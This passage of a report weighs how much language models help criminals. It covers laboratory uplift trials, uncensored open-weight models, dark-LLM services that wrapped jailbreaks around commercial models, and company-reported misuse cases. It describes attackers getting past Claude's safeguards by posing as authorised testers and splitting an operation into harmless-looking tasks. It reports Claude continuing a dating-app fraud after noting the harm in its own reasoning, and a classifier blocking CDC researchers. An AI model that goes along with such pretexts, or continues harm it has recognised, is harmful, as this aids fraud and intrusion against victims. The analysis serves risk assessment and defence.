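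The table compares the five trials for which there is most detail.

| Trial | People | Compared with | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Biology problems on a computer | Several from 2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Several from mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
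| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet only | Three days of laboratory work | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded first time with the model, 1 of 5 without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Search engine | Written attack plans | One unreleased model | Material improvement in radiological plans only |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Novices and experts | Same people without the model | Hacking challenges | Llama 3 405B | No significant improvement |

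None of these trials tested fraud, drugs or ordinary explosives, although the Ben-Gurion researchers' warning covered a wide range of crime. The results for biology may not apply to these crimes. A fraudster can send a persuasive letter as the model wrote it, whereas someone making a drug or a bomb would also have to do physical work, as the novices in the laboratory did.

### Why the gain shrinks in the laboratory

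Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on computer-based test questions, while Hong and colleagues found little or none in a laboratory, although both studies used many of the same models. The main reason is probably that a test question requires only a written answer, which a model can supply, while in a laboratory the user still has to carry out the work.

Much of the rest is tacit skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People learn these skills by practice and find them hard to put into words. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show them being done. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

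Models also make mistakes about physical things that a novice can't easily catch. For the DNA task, they often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect sequences. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried an earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

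More time can also reduce a model's advantage. Suppose that 10% of people can find a correct procedure in an hour with a search engine and 50% can with a model. A one-hour test would show a fivefold gain. Over eight weeks, perhaps 80% of the first group and 95% of the second would find it. If only one in ten of those people had the manual skill to carry it out, 8% of the first group and 9.5% of the second would finish, so most of the advantage would disappear even though the model was just as good. But eight weeks may have been too short for the harder tasks, and some people who got further with a model might have finished with more time.

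Hong and colleagues removed other obstacles that a real attacker would face. They supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let people attempt the steps separately. The trial therefore can't show whether a model would help someone find a supplier or set up a laboratory. Amazon's participants had to plan for such problems, but only on paper.

Finally, the novices may not have got the best out of the models. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using them, yet 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, even though pictures might have helped with problems they couldn't describe. More training might not have changed much, since people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell task. But in Zhang and colleagues' trial, models alone often beat the novices using them, so the models could give better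 advice than many people managed to use.

### Reassurance or early warning

The best argument for reassurance is that Hong and colleagues' novices mostly failed despite having advantages that few attackers would have. Someone else paid for the equipment, the safety classifiers were off, and nobody was trying to catch them. About 95% of those with models failed to complete the sequence, and they did no better than people with a search engine. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without them. A co-author of the trial writes in METR's post that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

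This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak of a mid-2025 chatbot would not have turned many beginners into competent virologists. It is less reassuring about people with some training, because Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist with good laboratory habits might need only the information a model can supply.

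Those who see the trial as an early warning can point out that it found signs of help at nearly every intermediate step. Its estimate is also uncertain enough that the true benefit could be substantial. More importantly, the models have changed. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Novices may also have become better at using models, and developers can connect models to tools that make up for some of a user's inexperience. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

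The early-warning argument is stronger for deciding how to guard current models, because the reassuring result comes from systems that people no longer need to use. But the argument depends on a prediction that better models will make people better at laboratory work. The difference between Zhang and colleagues' results and Hong and colleagues' shows that higher test scores don't guarantee this, and only another laboratory trial could settle whether it happens.

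Such a trial would be easier to interpret than the first because researchers now know roughly how often novices succeed unaided. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed a fivefold gain. The risk may rise less than the skill because most novices who gain skill presumably don't want to start an outbreak.

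METR's post recommends running trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models while it was under way. A company that waited for the results before building safeguards could have a dangerous model in public use for months. The post recommends that companies develop and test safeguards beforehand, so they can switch them on as soon as a trial shows a need.

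## Uncensored models, criminal services and recorded misuse

Someone who wants harmful help from a language model can download an open-weight model that no longer refuses, or pay for a service that claims to have no restrictions, instead of jailbreaking a well-guarded chatbot. Researchers who examined such services in 2023 found that most ran on ordinary commercial models. Companies have since documented many cases of hacking and fraud with AI, including several that needed no jailbreak that anyone has described. Cases involving biological or chemical weapons are much rarer and harder to interpret.

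### Models that no longer refuse

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to comply with harmful requests or, as Arditi and colleagues did, delete the internal activity behind its refusals. Most users don't have to make the change themselves, because other people publish altered models. *Malla*, a study of criminal AI services (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found one such model, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The paid service FreedomGPT used the same model.

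When OpenAI fixes a flaw in ChatGPT, every user gets the fix because the model runs on OpenAI's servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version or take down the download page, but neither step changes the copies already on other people's computers, and a criminal has good reason to keep the old version.

Three of the services that Lin and colleagues studied depended on two old OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. OpenAI retired both models in January 2024, and all three services stopped working. Another service, FreedomGPT, was still running that March.

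Closed models have generally been more capable than open-weight ones, which limits what a criminal gains by switching. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the two Davinci models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than two uncensored open-weight models did. That comparison is about three years old, and what matters most is how long the gap lasts. If a guarded model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in July, the guarded model's classifiers keep that ability from determined criminals for six months at most. After July, they restrict access only to what the guarded model still does better.

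A developer can shorten the delay by training its model on a stronger model's answers. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with Alibaba of doing this covertly. It says the operators had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, which helped to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also says a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about dangerous subjects, while Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so its account needs outside confirmation.

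### What was inside the criminal services

WormGPT and FraudGPT appeared on underground markets in July 2023, at €109 and €90 a month. They were the best-known dark LLMs, which sellers advertise to criminals as having no safeguards. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. All of them offered malicious code, and ten offered phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money.

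The researchers obtained working copies of nine services. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Other buyers on the forums complained that WormGPT and FraudGPT had cheated them too. Even so, WormGPT's two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in less than two months. These payments are good evidence that criminals wanted such a product, but very little evidence of what WormGPT could do.

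The researchers tried to identify the model behind each of the nine services they obtained by reading the source code where they had it, watching network traffic or checking the hosting page. Three services hid the model on their own servers, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which of six candidate models had written a reply.

| What the service supplied | Services |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak prompt, or a model with one already in place | CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT, probably EscapeGPT |
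| OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with no jailbreak identified | BadGPT |
| An older OpenAI model that needed no jailbreak | WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, DarkGPT |
| An open-weight model without refusals | FreedomGPT |

Four of the nine were therefore branded jailbreaks, and only one used an open-weight model. EscapeGPT's place in the table is less certain because the paper lists it as an uncensored model in one place but traces it to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak in another.

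Lin and colleagues also found 198 free malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. Of these, 196 used models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including 174 on GPT-3.5. This proportion probably overstates criminals' reliance on commercial models, since uncensored models that people run at home would not appear on either site. But it is consistent with a claim from the security company SlashNext, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends*, that most criminal chatbots merely connected to jailbroken public ones. SlashNext thought WormGPT was an exception.

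The products were mostly poor. Lin and colleagues asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known vulnerabilities. They received 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Some of the 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability. Seven programs succeeded against teaching software with deliberate flaws, so the services could produce basic attacks but not adapt them to a real target.

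The AI-written phishing emails were also less convincing than older ones written by people. In a test, 83 participants identified 78% of the AI-written emails and 69% of the human-written ones. They also wrongly suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, which suggests the test itself had made them wary. The emails had no sender addresses, which people often use to judge whether a message is genuine.

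These services used models from 2023, so a similar service today could be much better. The market has also moved towards selling access to the leading models. Criminals steal API keys, the credentials that let software use a model and bill a customer's account, and sell them through brokers. Anthropic describes one group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A genuine stolen key lets a criminal use the model under the real owner's account, which conceals the criminal's identity and gets around a ban. The model can still refuse requests, so the buyer may still need a jailbreak.

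### Attackers with little skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) contains the clearest claim that AI turned a beginner into a capable criminal. A seller in the UK used Claude to develop ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. From at least January 2025, the seller offered kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic says the software had working encryption and ways to avoid detection, and that the seller seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude.

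Anthropic's report on the ransomware seller doesn't describe a jailbreak. The seller may not have needed one, because a programmer can ask for most components of ransomware separately, and many of them, such as encryption, also have ordinary uses. However, Anthropic doesn't give the wording of the requests. The report describes the sales listings but no attack by a customer.

The judgement about the seller's skill is based on the seller's conversations with Claude. People sometimes ask an assistant for code they could write themselves, so an expert can look like a novice in such conversations. The report doesn't describe the seller trying to solve a problem alone and failing.

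AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) provides better evidence of the attacker's limits. A Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls, which control traffic into private networks, in over 55 countries. Amazon disclosed the campaign on 20 February, two days after it ended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026). The attacker found management pages that owners had left open to the internet and tried common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

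AWS rates the attackers' skill as low to medium. They used at least two commercial AI services to write their tools and plan each stage, and once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further. They took complete password databases from several organisations. But according to their own notes, they repeatedly failed when a system was up to date or a port was closed. They could not fix failed attacks or compile custom ones, and usually moved on to an easier target.

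AWS doesn't name the AI services or mention a jailbreak. The case suggests that models can help an unskilled attacker reach far more weakly protected targets without helping much against well-protected ones. Similarly, novices in the laboratory trial got further with some tasks but rarely finished the difficult sequence.

### Skilled attackers who work faster

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built their own framework in which Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. Anthropic said they got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless individually. The attackers already knew how to run an intrusion and used Claude mainly for labour.

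Anthropic's August 2025 report describes an earlier case in which a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal used a similar pretence, falsely telling Claude that they were an authorised security tester. They also listed their preferred methods, which suggests some experience, but Anthropic says Claude decided which data to take and how to word the threats.

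Pretending to be a tester counts as a jailbreak, and it is hard to prevent because real testers make the same requests and the model can't check who is asking.

By September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, helped by freely downloadable software. One group, whose activity was consistent with that of a known Russian espionage unit, used AI agents to monitor whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it when they had. Criminals thought to belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data on about 200 of its customers.

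The same report argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking activist who, apparently alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used Claude through stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and exploited a previously undocumented WordPress flaw. They also built a search engine that let people look up supporters of a political movement by name.

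One person plainly did what would once have taken a team, but it is less clear that the person was unskilled. Anthropic calls such activists "low-level", but it does not say what this one could do beforehand, and the operation began with a custom program for finding exposed keys. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in the report were undergraduates, but they may not have been novices either, since they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company.

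### Fraud made of ordinary messages

Many frauds consist of messages that would be harmless if the sender were honest. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep talking to what they thought were real people. Human workers joined video calls when a user became suspicious.

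The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but continued anyway. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model would not have prevented this, because flirting doesn't require such knowledge.

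North Korean workers obtained remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, then used Claude to write their code and emails. According to Anthropic, they apparently couldn't do basic programming or communicate professionally without it. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. A safety classifier that processed only their requests would have had little basis for distinguishing these from an ordinary employee's requests for help with a web page. Anthropic found many of the accounts partly through public reporting and information from other organisations.

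### Explosives, poisons and pathogens

On 1 January 2025 a serving US Army special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information that was already public, along with warnings. Neither the police nor OpenAI described a jailbreak. His military background makes him a poor example of a novice, and a record of his questions can't show whether he would have found the same answers with a search engine.

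In July 2026 Constantin relayed a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade to the model in summer 2025. Biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Because of this expert review, the report is better evidence of the quality of the answers than most reports of jailbreaks are, but it is weak evidence of the users' skill or intentions, and some may have been novelists or worried parents. The users also didn't need a jailbreak if ChatGPT answered when they asked directly.

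Blocking everyone who asks about such things can also hinder legitimate research. The same article reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Anthropic also published five cases of possible biological misuse and said it knew of no company that had published such cases before. All five cases involved working scientists, not beginners, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It considers the research dual-use, and in several cases it was concerned about links to state or military institutions. All the users had evaded its regional restrictions or hidden details of their work.

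The help researchers received depended heavily on what the classifier covered. It blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. A researcher working on bird flu had to use Anthropic's weakest models, which the company says provided mainly clerical help. But the classifier allowed a grant application on poxviruses because it concerned weakening a virus, and Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire application in about an hour. Two projects on toxins also went largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep known weapons from novices, and these scientists were designing new compounds.

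None of the five seems to have needed a universal jailbreak. The platform behind the chikungunya request instead used another company's model for sensitive questions that Claude would refuse.

The table sets out who acted in the main cases and what the model contributed.

| Case | Prior skill | What the model supplied | Jailbreak | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently little | Most of the difficult code | None described | Anthropic |
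| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Some, judging by the instructions | Intrusion, analysis, ransom notes | False claim of authorised testing | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | High | Most of the work of an intrusion | Posed as testers and split up tasks | Anthropic |
| Firewall attacks, 2026 | Low to medium | Tools and plans | None described | AWS |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Unclear | Attack code, agents, a search engine | None described | Anthropic |
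| Dating apps, 2026 | Professional app developers | Conversations | Instructions that looked like role play | Anthropic |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Military training | Information about explosives | None described | Police, OpenAI |
| Poison questions, 2025 | Unknown | Some accurate answers | None described | Wall Street Journal, via Constantin |
| Five biological cases, 2026 | Working scientists | Drafting, analysis, design | None described | Anthropic |

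### What the records leave out

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or how skilled the average offender is. The many reported cases involving Claude don't mean that criminals prefer it, since Anthropic publishes more detail than most of its competitors.

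The record also depends on chance. AWS learned so much about the firewall attackers because they had left their plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could open. More careful attackers would have left less evidence, so the record overrepresents those who make mistakes.

When someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer has no log of what they do. Anthropic may catch criminals who use Claude, but it can't see those who use local models. Investigators may find traces on a seized computer, or recognise the style of AI-written code as AWS did, but only after they have found an attack. The small number of recorded cases involving open-weight models stripped of their safeguards is therefore weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

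None of these sources shows what would have happened without the model. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, but it has no comparison group, so its figures for uplift would be investigators' estimates. Police files have the same gap, because suspects' chat histories record what they asked but seldom what else they could have consulted. The companies also have a commercial interest in the answer, since a report that criminals did remarkable things with Claude advertises the product as well as warning of the danger. But vendors' reports can also temper such claims, as AWS's did by carefully describing the attackers' failures.

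Even with these biases, the difference between cybercrime and biological or chemical weapons is probably real. Far more people want money than want to cause an epidemic. A cybercriminal can also test a model's code within seconds, send any errors back to the model, and try again on hundreds of targets, with only a few attempts needing to succeed. Someone making a weapon still has to do the physical work and may not discover a mistake for weeks.

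But part of the difference comes from where people look. Lin and colleagues deliberately searched markets for malicious code and other cyber products, so their study would have missed a trade in advice about drugs or poisons. Data theft is also more likely to be discovered, because the database's owner usually notices eventually, while a failed attempt to grow a pathogen may have no victim and leave no public trace.

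Better safeguards can also make misuse harder to see. After Anthropic banned the chikungunya platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days and then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude didn't answer the questions that went to other companies' models, but Anthropic's investigators could no longer read them.
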